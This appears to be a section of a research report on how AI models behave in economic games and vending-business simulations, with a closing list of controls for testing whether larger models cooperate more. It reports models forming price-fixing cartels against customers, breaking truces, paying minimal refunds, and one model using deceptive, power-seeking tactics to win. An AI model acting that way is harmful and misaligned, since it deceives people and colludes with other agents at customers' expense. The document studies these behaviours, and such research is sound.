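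Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to Andon Labs counts reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A model that joins more truces has more chances to break one, so these counts don't show how often each model broke the truces it joined. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later proposed similar schemes.

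As in the pricing test by Lu and colleagues, cooperation between sellers costs customers money, so keeping a price-fixing pact isn't prosocial toward customers, and breaking it may even help them. Refunds are a more direct sign of how a model treats customers, and Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

A model that cooperates in economic games won't necessarily behave well in other settings. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models in Affonso's study, but Andon Labs reports that it used deceptive and power-seeking tactics to win at Vending-Bench. Affonso's example prompt set no goal, while Vending-Bench rewards profit, so either the goal or the setting could explain the difference in behavior. But Kumar and colleagues found that cooperative play in economic games predicted how well teams of models did scientific work. Economic games may therefore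 predict teamwork better than they predict how models behave when competing for money.

Collusion didn't steadily rise or fall with newer releases in this task either. Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. Soon afterwards, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

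### Controls for a comparison of sizes

A sound test of whether larger models cooperate more needs the following controls:

- Compare several sizes from one family, with published parameter counts and the same post-training.
- Give every size the same opponents, unlike Affonso's two price tiers, and the same number of visible past rounds.
- Run each game both once and repeatedly, with no stated goal, with the player's own points as the goal and with the group's total as the goal.
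- Use neutral labels and randomize the order of the options. In GT-HarmBench's coordination games, random ordering lowered success by 10.5 points on average but by only 3 to 6 points in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fixed order can therefore distort weaker models' results more.
- Multiply the payoffs by several constants, and test more than one story and language, after checking that every translation states the same goal.
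- Include a game in which contributing helps nobody, such as the zero-risk game, to detect models that contribute out of habit.
- Play enough independent games. When cooperation rates are near 50%, measuring a gap between two models to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 one-shot games per model.

Researchers should then report the gap between model sizes under each condition, because an average across conditions can hide a reversal. Such tests are affordable for small models. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 games with each model, which cost from $3.68 in total for GPT-5.4 Nano to $67 for Grok 4.20.
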